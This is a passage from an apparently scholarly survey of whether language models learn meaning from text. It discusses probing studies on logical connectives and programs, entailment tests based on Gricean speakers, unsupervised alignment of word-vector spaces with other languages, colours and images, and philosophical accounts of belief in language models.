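Merrill and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 because it produced suitably varied texts. At that value, the score for 110 followed by 010 is about 2.8. With $\alpha = 1$ it would be exactly zero, and the test would wrongly classify this pair as an entailment. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would be $-0.35$, so the informative pair would score below an entailed one. The direction of the test therefore depends on $\alpha$, even for Gricean speakers.

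### Telling AND from OR

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021), in *AND does not mean OR*, used propositional logic, which builds sentences from simple statements using the connectives "and", "or" and "not". Their version had 5,000 simple statements and five interchangeable symbols for each connective. They reasoned that if a model had learned the connectives' meanings, its vectors would be similar within the five AND symbols and within the five OR symbols, but different between the two groups.

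They trained four models with 192,000 to 545,000 weights on four kinds of corpus, each with 100,000 sentences:

- any grammatical sentence;
- only sentences that could be true, so that "A and not A" never appeared;
- the shortest sentence that was true in two target worlds and false in two others;
- sentences that could be true, each followed by the truth values of its simple statements.

Nearly all the models separated NOT from the other connectives, but they could do this from grammar alone, since NOT attaches to one sentence and the others join two. Only the smaller of the two transformers fully separated AND from OR, and only when the corpus included truth values.

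No model could have succeeded on the corpus of all grammatical sentences, at least if its grammar used AND and OR equally often, because exchanging the two throughout would leave every probability the same. The distribution therefore didn't fix the difference between them. Removing contradictions breaks this symmetry, so the distribution of the filtered corpus did fix the difference, but it probably provided little evidence of it. Models trained on the unfiltered corpus produced contradictions in at most 2.3% of their sentences, which suggests there were few to remove.

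Traylor and colleagues looked only at the vector for each symbol as it enters the network, and caution that later layers could encode the difference. Learning from images as well as text seems to help somewhat. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), models that learned to answer questions about pictures beat chance on both "and" and "or", though they did worse when the two words led to opposite answers.

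### Equations between formulas

Wu and colleagues gave their models more direct evidence by training them only on equations between two formulas with the same truth value, such as $(T \land F) = (F \lor F)$, where $T$ means true and $F$ means false. The language was transparent, meaning that a formula had the same value wherever it appeared. They trained two models of about 87 million weights on 819 million of these equations. One predicted each token from those before it, as GPT-2 does, and the other filled in blanks, as BERT does.

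A probe on the first model's hidden states predicted with 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas had the same value, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also tested the output probabilities directly. They put a formula on one side of an equation and an expression such as $(T \land \_)$ on the other, then checked whether the model gave $T$ or $F$ the higher probability in the blank. The GPT-2-style model was correct 97.0% of the time and the BERT-style model 95.4%.

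They then changed the semantics but kept the grammar, so that writing $\neg T$ also turned certain other $T$s in the formula into $F$s. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%. On the direct test, the BERT-style model dropped to 50.4%, while the GPT-2-style model still averaged 91.1%, though its accuracy varied widely with the form of the blank. The new language is harder to evaluate even for someone who knows the rules, so the loss of transparency may not explain the whole drop.

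Even in the transparent language, learning depended on equations that look useless. Without equations of the form $a = a$, the probe's accuracy was 50.5%. Adding them raised it to 92.7%, and also adding the reverse of every equation raised it to 98.8%. The distribution fixed the right answers in all three cases, because the text never equated a true formula with a false one. But the model could extract those answers only when the text made it obvious how "=" works. Wu and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees English corpora will include sentences like "Corgis are Corgis" alongside "Corgis are the cutest dogs".

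A perfect score on these tests would not settle what the connectives mean. If $T$ is read as false, $F$ as true, $\land$ as "or" and $\lor$ as "and", with $\neg$ unchanged, every formula changes its truth value. Any two formulas that had the same value therefore still do, so every equation in the corpus remains correct, as do the model's answers. The corpus fixes the semantics only up to this exchange, which is much like the ambiguity between truthful speakers and consistent liars.

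Wu and colleagues also tested context-dependence in English. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she doesn't know that Gagarin was the first. But "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. The researchers included one verb of each kind in every sentence, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the verb. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large got 50.4% and 51.0% right, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about current models, because both models are from the late 2010s and the probe used a single vector per sentence.

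### Programs for a simulated robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model with 350 million weights on 500,000 short programs. Each program directs Karel, a simulated robot that moves, turns and handles markers on an eight-by-eight grid. In the training text, five pairs of grids came before each program, showing the situation before and after it ran but never the steps in between. These pairs resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller thought a learner would need prior knowledge to interpret, but this model learned only by predicting the next token.

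Given grids for 10,000 new tasks, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter of training. Throughout the first half, the model was right about 10% of the time, and its programs were often repetitive. By the three-quarter mark its programs were varied, but only 25% were correct.

Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the hidden states as the model wrote each command. Average accuracy ranged from 63.2% for the simplest probe to 82.3% for the most powerful. But if the hidden states contained only a list of commands, a powerful probe might learn to run the program itself. To check this, the researchers changed what the commands did, reran the same programs, and trained new probes on the old hidden states. If those states contained only the commands,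 the new probes should be about as accurate as the original ones.

Swapping "turn left" and "turn right" lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the probe. Reassigning all five commands lowered it by 6.2 to 12.4 points. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because a probe has more to track after the reassignment. Two of the five original commands handle markers and don't change the robot's position or direction, but every reassigned command moves or turns it. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the drop it caused grew as the model got better at writing programs. The model probably represents some of what the commands do, though the raw figure of 82.3% overstates the evidence for this.

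### Why some models succeeded

| Study | Evidence about meaning in the text | Largest model | Where the researchers looked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | What Gricean speakers choose to say | Trigram model | Output probabilities | Entailed pairs scored closer to zero on average |
| Traylor and colleagues | From none to explicit truth values | 545,000 weights | Vectors for single symbols | One model fully separated AND from OR, on one corpus |
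| Wu and colleagues | Equations between formulas | 87 million weights | Hidden states and output probabilities | Nearly perfect when transparent, worse when not |
| Jin and Rinard | Grids before and after each program | 350 million weights | Hidden states and finished programs | 92.4% of programs correct |

The successful neural networks were far larger than those of Traylor and colleagues, and were trained on text that ties sentences closely to truth values or results. Because the studies differ in both model size and training text, comparing them can't show which mattered more. Wu and colleagues' comparison of training with and without $a = a$ is clearer, because they changed only the training text and accuracy went from guessing to above 90%. But explicit evidence isn't always enough. Traylor and colleagues put the truth values after every sentence in one corpus, and three of their four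 models still did not completely separate AND from OR. Those models may have been too small, or may have encoded the difference somewhere other than in the vectors for single symbols. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It reviews experiments with artificial languages and worlds, and concludes that trained models often contain geometrically organised representations of meaning.

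### The entailment test on English

Merrill, Wu and colleagues computed the score $\hat{E}(x,y)$ for pairs of English sentences, using probabilities from twelve language models. The score requires only four log probabilities per pair. The models came from six families released between 2019 and 2023, and the largest had 70 billion weights.

The main data came from four collections of sentence pairs with entailment labels: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (392,702), WaNLI (102,885) and ANLI (100,459). The measure of success was AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A score with an AUC of 0.3 is as informative as one with 0.7, as long as someone knows to reverse it.

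Under the original theory, sentences that add information should score higher than entailed ones. On all four collections, entailed sentences tended to score higher instead, and the reversed score predicted entailment better than chance and better than a baseline based on sentence length. The scores of the two groups still overlapped considerably, even for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Models that were better at predicting ordinary web text also did better on the reversed test.

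Contradictions complicate this comparison. Speakers rarely contradict themselves, so contradictory pairs should get the lowest scores even under the original theory. If half the non-entailed pairs were contradictions and half added information, entailed pairs in a perfect Gricean corpus would score above the contradictions and below the pairs that added information, giving an AUC of 0.5 in either direction. Merrill, Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without contradictions, and the reversal remained.

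They also built targeted sets from templates, each of which isolates one kind of entailment.

| Set | Opening sentence | Entailed | Not entailed | Direction that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James | James or Olivia | James and Olivia | Original |
| Numbers | At least two crops failed | At least one | At least three | Mostly original |
| Quantifiers | All the crops failed | Some | None | Reversed |
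| Passives | Olivia saw Mia | Mia was seen | Olivia was seen | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake | Liam baked a cake | Liam baked Noah | Reversed |

Some of these reversals are less surprising than they look. "None of the crops failed" contradicts the opening sentence, so the original theory also predicts that it will score below "some". "Liam baked Noah" is strange in any context, and the score may not fully correct for that. The number and connective sets, which compare an entailed sentence with one that adds information in nearly the same words, are the closest to the example of John's cats, and the original theory mostly gets their direction right. The passives are the clearest exception.

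### Learned weights and changes during training

Merrill, Wu and colleagues also used a simple regression to learn the best weights for the four log probabilities from labelled pairs, rather than fixing the weights in advance. On the four main collections, the weights for $\log p(xy)$ and $\log p(x\,\text{END})$ were about equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the reversed test. The weights for the two terms involving only $y$ were smaller and less consistent, but their averages across models also matched the reversed pattern. The researchers suspect that models overestimate how often people repeat a sentence exactly, which could explain the smaller weights.

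So most of the prediction comes from how likely $y$ is after $x$, which copying could explain. Entailed sentences tend to reuse words from the sentence before, and a model that tends to copy will make them more probable for that reason alone. A baseline based on length does not rule this out, but the number and connective sets mostly do, because both continuations share about the same number of words with the opening sentence. The reversal largely disappears in those sets.

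The researchers also followed one model, Pythia-12b, through its training. The reversed test performed better as training progressed, with a sharp improvement on RTE, MNLI and WaNLI at around one billion tokens. The model therefore learns whatever the test measures from text, but this could be either sensitivity to entailment or a habit of reusing words.

### Why the sign might reverse

Merrill, Wu and colleagues think the reversal reflects how people write, since their corpus study found far more entailed sentences than Gricean speakers should produce. The true rates may well be higher, because the researchers counted only sentences that both their automatic classifiers marked as entailed. The classifiers often disagreed. On the question-and-answer site, one marked 1.63% of sentences and the other marked 8.16%.

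About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained at length about the texture and taste of some oysters and then wrote "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." The reader already knows this from the details, which makes the sentence easy to take in, but it also clarifies why the reviewer included them.

Repetition to guard against mishearing doesn't seem to cause the reversal. The researchers repeated the opening sentence five times, which should cancel this effect, and the test still worked only in reverse. The repetitions made the test more accurate, but adding blank spaces instead helped almost as much, so the improvement probably came from giving the model more steps of computation.

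They prefer the explanation that giving reasons first makes a conclusion easier to process. They tested for this effect by putting irrelevant sentences between a premise and its consequence, as in "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo. Olivia lives in France." In all the models with around 70 billion weights, the score fell as the number of irrelevant sentences rose, while smaller models gave mixed results. They call this weak evidence, and a simple association between "Paris" and "France" might also weaken with distance.

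Their account also has trouble explaining the sets that follow the original direction. They suggest that "I saw James" can't prepare a reader for "James or Olivia" because Olivia is new. That may be right, but the number set still mostly follows the original direction, even though "at least two crops failed" introduces everything the reader needs for "at least one crop failed".

The original Gricean speaker could also produce a reversal. If $\alpha$ is below 1, $(\alpha - 1)\log(1/q)$ is negative, and sentences that add information score below entailed ones. The Gricean cat example had a reversal even at $\alpha = 1$. Its score for "A entails B" was $-0.99$, because speakers who believe John has two cats seldom open with "at least one". A lower $\alpha$ also allows more redundancy. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the limit on the probability of an entailed sentence rises from $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-4}$, or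 1.8%, close to the highest rate in the corpus study (1.88%). So neither the reversal nor the amount of redundancy refutes the Gricean speaker in general. But a low $\alpha$ wouldn't by itself explain why numbers and connectives behave differently from passives.

Finally, as Merrill, Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the models' probabilities may be wrong. In that case the reversal would be evidence about language models, not about how people write.

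### What a reversed test supports

The reversed test is evidence that a model's output probabilities contain information about entailment. An entailment isomorphism would have to classify every pair correctly, and the test does not show one, because the scores overlap too much and the best direction changes from one construction to another.

The test also relied on human labels. The researchers compared the score with these labels to learn whether a high score indicated entailment or its absence, and the regression learned its weights from the same kind of labels. Someone who knew no English and had only the table of text probabilities couldn't tell which it indicated, let alone which constructions were exceptions. To use the table, they would need either some known entailments to start from or a correct theory of how speakers choose their sentences.

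### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have rerun the entailment test on the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026. Theories of the speaker have developed, but mostly in other directions. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) still has speakers weigh usefulness against effort, and adapts their choices to each partner. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) adds norms for different speech acts, which sometimes allow a speaker to say something literally false. It aims to explain Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it", rather than why people state conclusions their readers could have drawn. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) models how listeners work out which of Grice's maxims a speaker has flouted. Its Gricean version fitted human responses best overall, but a version with plain intuitive assumptions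 did about as well in some analyses.

Repeated words are not always redundant, so a closer look at repetition might help. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studies lists of alternatives in which the same item appears twice but has a different function each time. Language models handle these lists by tying each occurrence to its surrounding context. But the entailment test uses $p(yy)$ on the assumption that the second $y$ adds nothing.

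Other researchers have looked for traces of meaning in word probabilities without using entailment. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025), Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues compared sentences like "It was so big that it fell over" and "I was so happy that I was freed". In the first, the size causes the fall, and in the second, being freed causes the happiness. An earlier study had reported that language models failed to tell such sentences apart reliably. Rozner and colleagues hid the word "so" and measured the probability that RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model from 2019, gave it. A single probability cut-off sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, although the researchers chose the cut-off using those same sentences and had corrected a few labels.

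The method works because "It was very big that it fell over" is ungrammatical, whereas "I was very happy that I was freed" is fine. The probabilities reflect which words can appear in a sentence, and here that differs along with the causal relation. Rozner and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such links. In a sentence about buying a hammer at a hardware store, "hardware" and "hammer" also affect each other's probabilities, but only because the words are related in topic.

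## Whether the structure of word use matches the structure of the world

Entailments don't determine what sentences are about, so the sentences about John's cats could equally be about bicycles in a shed. But text also contains graded patterns. People write "orange" in contexts more like those of "red" than those of "blue", and orange also looks more like red than like blue. If such patterns matched the similarities among colours closely enough, someone with only the text and a box of paint samples might work out which word goes with which sample.

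Researchers usually represent a word's use as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that tend to occur nearby. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors, so a vocabulary can be treated as a set of points in which such words lie close together. Colours, photographs and Finnish words can each form a set of points too. Two sets with similar enough shapes could be aligned without a dictionary to match their points.

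### Laying one cloud over another

Suppose that, among the vectors for three unknown words, "blick" and "dax" are 3 apart, "dax" and "wug" 4, and "blick" and "wug" 5. Suppose also that red and orange are 3 apart, red and blue 4, and orange and blue 5. To match these distances, "dax" has to be red, because both are part of the shortest and the middle distance. That makes "blick" orange and "wug" blue. Each of the other five pairings gets at least two distances wrong.

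If all three distances were 4, all six pairings would fit exactly, and if only two were equal, two pairings would. With distances of 3, 4 and 4.1, only one pairing fits exactly, but a small measurement error could favour a wrong one. So distances can identify the parts of an irregular structure, but in a symmetric one they leave ties that more precise measurement cannot break.

There are too many ways to pair 200,000 words to try them all, so *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) searches for a rotation instead, because rotating (or reflecting) a cloud preserves all its distances. The method starts with vectors of 300 numbers, computed separately from the Wikipedias of two languages. A small neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish rotated English vectors from, say, Spanish ones, while training adjusts the rotation $W$ to make it fail.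 If the clouds have the same irregular shape, the discriminator should fail when each word lies near its translation.

Next they take common words that are each other's nearest neighbours and treat these pairs as a provisional dictionary. With the paired vectors as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the rotation that brings the pairs closest together has an exact solution:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = YX^\top .$$

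The last equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix.

To translate a word, one could take the nearest vector in the other language, but some vectors, known as hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues correct for this by scoring a source word $x$ and a candidate $y$ as

$$2\cos(Wx, y) - r_T(Wx) - r_S(y),$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point the same way and each $r$ is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high $r$ and loses its advantage.

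### From one language to another

Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 words per language pair and counted a translation as right only if it ranked first among 200,000 candidates. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić then tried the method on other languages. Both teams compared it with versions that started from known word pairs. Conneau and colleagues took these from a 5,000-word dictionary, while Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled identically in both languages.

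| English to | Tested by | No known pairs | Some known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Conneau and colleagues | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| Russian | Conneau and colleagues | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | Conneau and colleagues | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Hungarian | Søgaard and colleagues | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Greek | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.07% | 43.0% |
| Finnish | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.09% | 28.0% |
| Estonian | Søgaard and colleagues | 0.00% | 31.5% |

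The Spanish result is remarkable, since guessing would be right about once in 200,000 tries. The failures are harder to interpret. A far larger Finnish corpus, of 1.7 billion words, didn't help. But when the algorithm started from words spelled identically in both languages, a rotation translated 28% of the Finnish words, so the two clouds have some shape in common. Søgaard and colleagues also mention that about one run in ten for Greek, Finnish and Estonian did as well as Turkish, which scored 33%. At least part of the failure is therefore due to the search, and the text may contain a match that the algorithm usually misses.

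The structure of word use does not match exactly across languages. When Søgaard and colleagues linked each of the ten most common English nouns to its nearest neighbour, and did the same for their German translations, the two networks differed. Of ten random samples of English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one gave identical networks. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) reports that such networks become more alike when the word vectors have fewer dimensions, which suggests that languages share more of their broad structure than of their detail.

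The method also needs two communities that write about similar things. For English and Italian, Conneau and colleagues got 45.1% with vectors from general web text and 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia. They attribute most of the gain to the change of corpus. Wikipedias in different languages cover many of the same topics in much the same way.

Someone who understands English could use an alignment between English and Spanish patterns of word use to learn what "gato" means, but someone who understands neither language would learn only that Spanish speakers use "gato" much as English speakers use "cat". Linking either word to cats requires aligning patterns of word use with a structure that comes from something other than text.

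### Colour words and directions

Colour is a good test because researchers have measured its structure independently of language. In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) located 18 common English colour words in this space by averaging the colour samples that 51 people had labelled with each word. They compared the similarities between the colours with the similarities between the words' vectors.

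The measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of BERT scored 0.24 when the words appeared in fixed sentence frames. Ignoring ties, the two spaces therefore agree about 62% of the time on which of two pairs of colours is more alike. Shuffling the colours removed any significant correlation. Simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.11 to 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word a single vector, scored 0.23, so BERT added very little on this measure.

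Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from vectors to colours and tested it on colour samples left out of the fitting. BERT's best score, the share of variation explained minus the share explained after shuffling, was 0.76. This result may look much stronger partly because they represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the names people gave it. Those averages contain information about how people name colours, whatever the word vectors are like. Even random vectors might therefore do well, and the simple counts scored 0.70 to 0.72.

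Both tests started with the correct pairing of words and colours, so neither tried to find it. Eighteen words can be paired with eighteen colours in about $6.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways. Even if only one shuffled pairing in a thousand fitted as well as the correct one, there would be about six trillion alternatives. A correlation can therefore be highly significant and still be far too weak to identify the correct pairing.

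Knowing what a few words stand for can make up for a weak or symmetric structure. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, taught language models what some words stood for in a simple grid world and tested them on related words, for instance teaching "left" and testing "right". These two words are nearly symmetric, because swapping them throughout a description of a grid gives a good description of its mirror image, but one example of "left" settles what both mean. The models generalised to several concepts they had not been taught, and Patel and Pavlick suggest that text alone might give a model enough conceptual structure to need only a little grounding. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) extends the idea to different kinds of word, for instance by using "sphere" to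 help ground "round".

### Language models and vision models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, their internal representations converge on a common model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the main test, which uses a set of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Within that set, a vision model is used to find each image's ten nearest neighbours, and a language model to find each caption's ten nearest. The score is the share of neighbours that the image and its caption have in common. Chance would give a score of about 0.01, and one typical pair of models scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

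When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million images instead of about a thousand, the score for text and images fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so searching more images does not by itself explain the drop. Counting the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours also kept the score for text and images stable. This suggests that vision and language models largely agree on which things are cars, but much less on which cars are most alike.

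Koepke and colleagues tested whether incomplete captions explain the mismatch by generating captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch lies in the data and will not disappear with scale. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97. For analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", every text model ranked the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for vision models. Part of that gap is unsurprising because some concepts, such as countries, are hard to show in a photograph.

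Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper networks get higher scores by chance, and corrects for this by shuffling the data. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

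Researchers disagree about whether better language models still match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that it continues when the captions are clean and informative. On one set of detailed captions, language models' similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and still at 0.59 after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length. The shared-neighbour score exceeded 0.3 on two datasets, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 images at a time, so their results don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

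The most impressive evidence uses words and image categories already known to match. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found for each word the direction in a language model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They found similar directions for the categories of image classifiers that had not been trained on text. They then used nearly 600 category names to fit a rotation from the word directions to the classifier directions, and tested it on 120 other names. Adding the rotated vector for a new word raised the classifier's score for that category above almost all the rest. This agreement is finer than the difference between "car" and "bird", but people chose the categories, and they chose ones that have names.

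Without known pairs, the best results still come from text alone. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between the vectors that different models assign to whole passages, using a separate set of a million passages for each model. For one pair of models, 91% of translated vectors were closest to the correct target out of 8,192, while matching the two sets of vectors without translation got none right. Accuracy was much lower on medical records for many pairs of models, and ranged from 0 to 35% when the target was CLIP, a model trained on both captions and images. Jha and colleagues gave CLIP only text. Koepke and colleagues mention attempts to match images and words without known pairs, but these have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories.

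### Building word vectors from facts

One can also build word vectors from facts about the world and see whether they resemble vectors built from text. Kuzmenko and Herbelot, in *Distributional semantics in the real world*, used 108,077 images in which people had labelled the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They treated the labels as a list of facts and built vectors from them, using no running text. The vector for "dog" adds up what is true of all the dogs in the images, such as how many chew a ball.

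Similarities between the vectors built from relations had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of how related two words are, whereas vectors from a comparable amount of Wikipedia text reached only about 0.2. Further processing raised the figure to 0.65, close to the 0.72 that other researchers had achieved with 2.6 billion words of text. The word pairs differed somewhat between these tests, and the labels behind the relation-based vectors are not pure facts, because they record what people thought worth mentioning. But the result helps explain why text and the world might match, since much of what people write about dogs describes what dogs do.

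Adding up the facts about all dogs loses information about individual dogs. In *Ideal Words*, Herbelot and Copestake (2021) propose a space that keeps this information by having one dimension for each individual or group. Suppose the world contains only a beech and an elm. If we leave out the dimension for the pair, "beech" is $(1,0)$, "elm" is $(0,1)$ and "tree" is $(1,1)$. These vectors are the words' extensions, and they show that every beech is a tree. But constructing them requires sentences marked as true or false, which an ordinary corpus doesn't provide.

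Someone who knew only the distances between these vectors would again be unable to tell which was "beech" and which was "elm", because both are equally far from "tree". Putnam was in much the same position, as Herbelot and Copestake recount. He knew that beeches and elms were different kinds of tree but couldn't tell which was which.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough things in it has any structure you like, provided you can choose the relations. For example, we could pair 18 colour words with 18 bicycles at random and define the "distance" between two bicycles as the distance between their words. The two structures would match perfectly, but all we would learn about the bicycles is that there are 18 of them.

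A linear map can be nearly as permissive. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can take a set of vectors to chosen targets if and only if every linear relation among the vectors also holds among the targets. Eighteen vectors with hundreds of coordinates usually have no linear relations among them, so a linear map can send them exactly to any 18 points, including the colours in the wrong order. A rotation is much more restrictive because it must preserve distances.

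The objection defeats the claim that some match exists, but not the claim that word use matches relations fixed beforehand, such as how different two colours look to people. It also doesn't explain successful predictions about new cases. The invented distance between bicycles gives no prediction about a nineteenth bicycle, whereas Murphy and Brostow's rotation predicted the effect of words it had not been fitted on.

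How well text and images match depends on which relations count. They match fairly well if all that matters is which things are near each other in a small collection, but much less well if the exact order of similarities matters. Lewis's appeal to naturalness would help here too, since visual similarity is surely more natural than the invented distance between bicycles. But nothing in the text specifies that its structure should match the visual one, so the investigator has to assume that.

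### What a match adds to entailment

Colour words show what similarities add to entailments. "The ball is entirely red" entails that it is not entirely blue, and the same holds for any two of red, yellow, green and blue, so permuting the four words preserves all these entailments. Similarities can rule out many of the permutations, and a close enough match with colour space would also rule out reading the words as being about bicycles. Nobody would need to point at a sample, but the investigator would first have to assume that visual similarity was the relation to look for.

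Even a perfect match between words and kinds of thing wouldn't settle which of two similar cats is Tom. It also wouldn't distinguish water from its counterpart on Twin Earth. The two liquids look alike and their names occur in the same sentences, so they would have the same place among the words and among the things. Truthful speakers and consistent liars can also produce identical texts, and therefore identical word vectors. The vector for "red" would then match the colour red in both communities, although the liars' sentence "The ball is red" is true only when the ball is some other colour.

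## What it would take for a language model to have beliefs

The proofs about entailment assume that each speaker has a belief state $w$, but we can't simply assume that a language model has one. Whether its output probabilities reveal its beliefs depends partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia, sends a tourist who wants to see the federal parliament to Canberra, and corrects a draft that puts the government in Sydney. We could predict all three by assuming that the model believes Canberra is the capital and wants to be helpful. Interpretationists hold that having the belief consists in being predictable in this way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to Davidson and to Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1981 that anything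 whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a more exact version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

The best argument for interpretationism is that people have always attributed beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head. If a Martian talked and acted just as we do, it would seem prejudiced to deny that it had beliefs just because its brain worked differently.

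A language model's behaviour consists of the tokens it produces. Even an agent that books flights does so by writing commands. The output distribution therefore covers everything the model would do in response to any text, including text nobody will ever type, and an interpretationist has no further evidence to consider.

Two interpretations of a model may still fit its outputs equally well. A model that says Australia's capital is Sydney may be mistaken, or it may know that the capital is Canberra and want to mislead. If it sends a tourist who wants to see the capital to Canberra, the second interpretation is better. If no prompt would favor one over the other, an interpretationist can say, as Quine did about translation, that there is no fact about which is right. On this account, output probabilities fix a model's beliefs except where equally good interpretations disagree.

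### Belief as an internal state with a role

On representational accounts, a belief is a state inside the system. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes it as a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things, and plays a certain role in how the system works.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why one might look inside a model even if one wouldn't do so with a person. To find out whether someone thinks rain is likelier than snow, you can offer them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can read and edit its hidden states, which they can hardly do with a person's. (Models that carry out long tasks as agents now provide much more behaviour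 to interpret than models did in 2024.)

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, which means that most of the sentences the state marks as true should be true, on subjects the model ought to know. A fair test could include "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Keynesian economics is broadly correct." This requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Accuracy is not enough, because the sentences in any usable test are also easy to verify online, and the state might be marking whether a sentence is easy to verify rather than whether it is true.

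Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If the state marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of either as false. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark it as both even and odd.

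Uniformity means that one way of reading the model's state works across subjects. For example, a method developed on sentences about the locations of cities should also work on sentences about the sizes of numbers. Early probes for truth did not meet these standards, and some failed on sentences containing "not".

Finally, the model has to use the state. Suppose researchers edit the state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it marks the sentence as false. If they then ask the model which to take out into the rain, an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, it should stop recommending the umbrella.

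Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all four standards without being a belief. A builder may budget for the highest cost estimate without believing the job will cost that much. Philosophers call this acceptance. It guides action and has to be fairly coherent, but it changes with the stakes, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what the model does. If this is right, researchers can't identify a model's beliefs from its internals alone, even if beliefs are internal states.

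A state that made no difference to any output, on any prompt, would not count as a belief on either account, because both require that a belief be used. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier found right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. This is evidence that the models held accurate information, but it does not by itself show that they used it.

### A machine that looks up its answers

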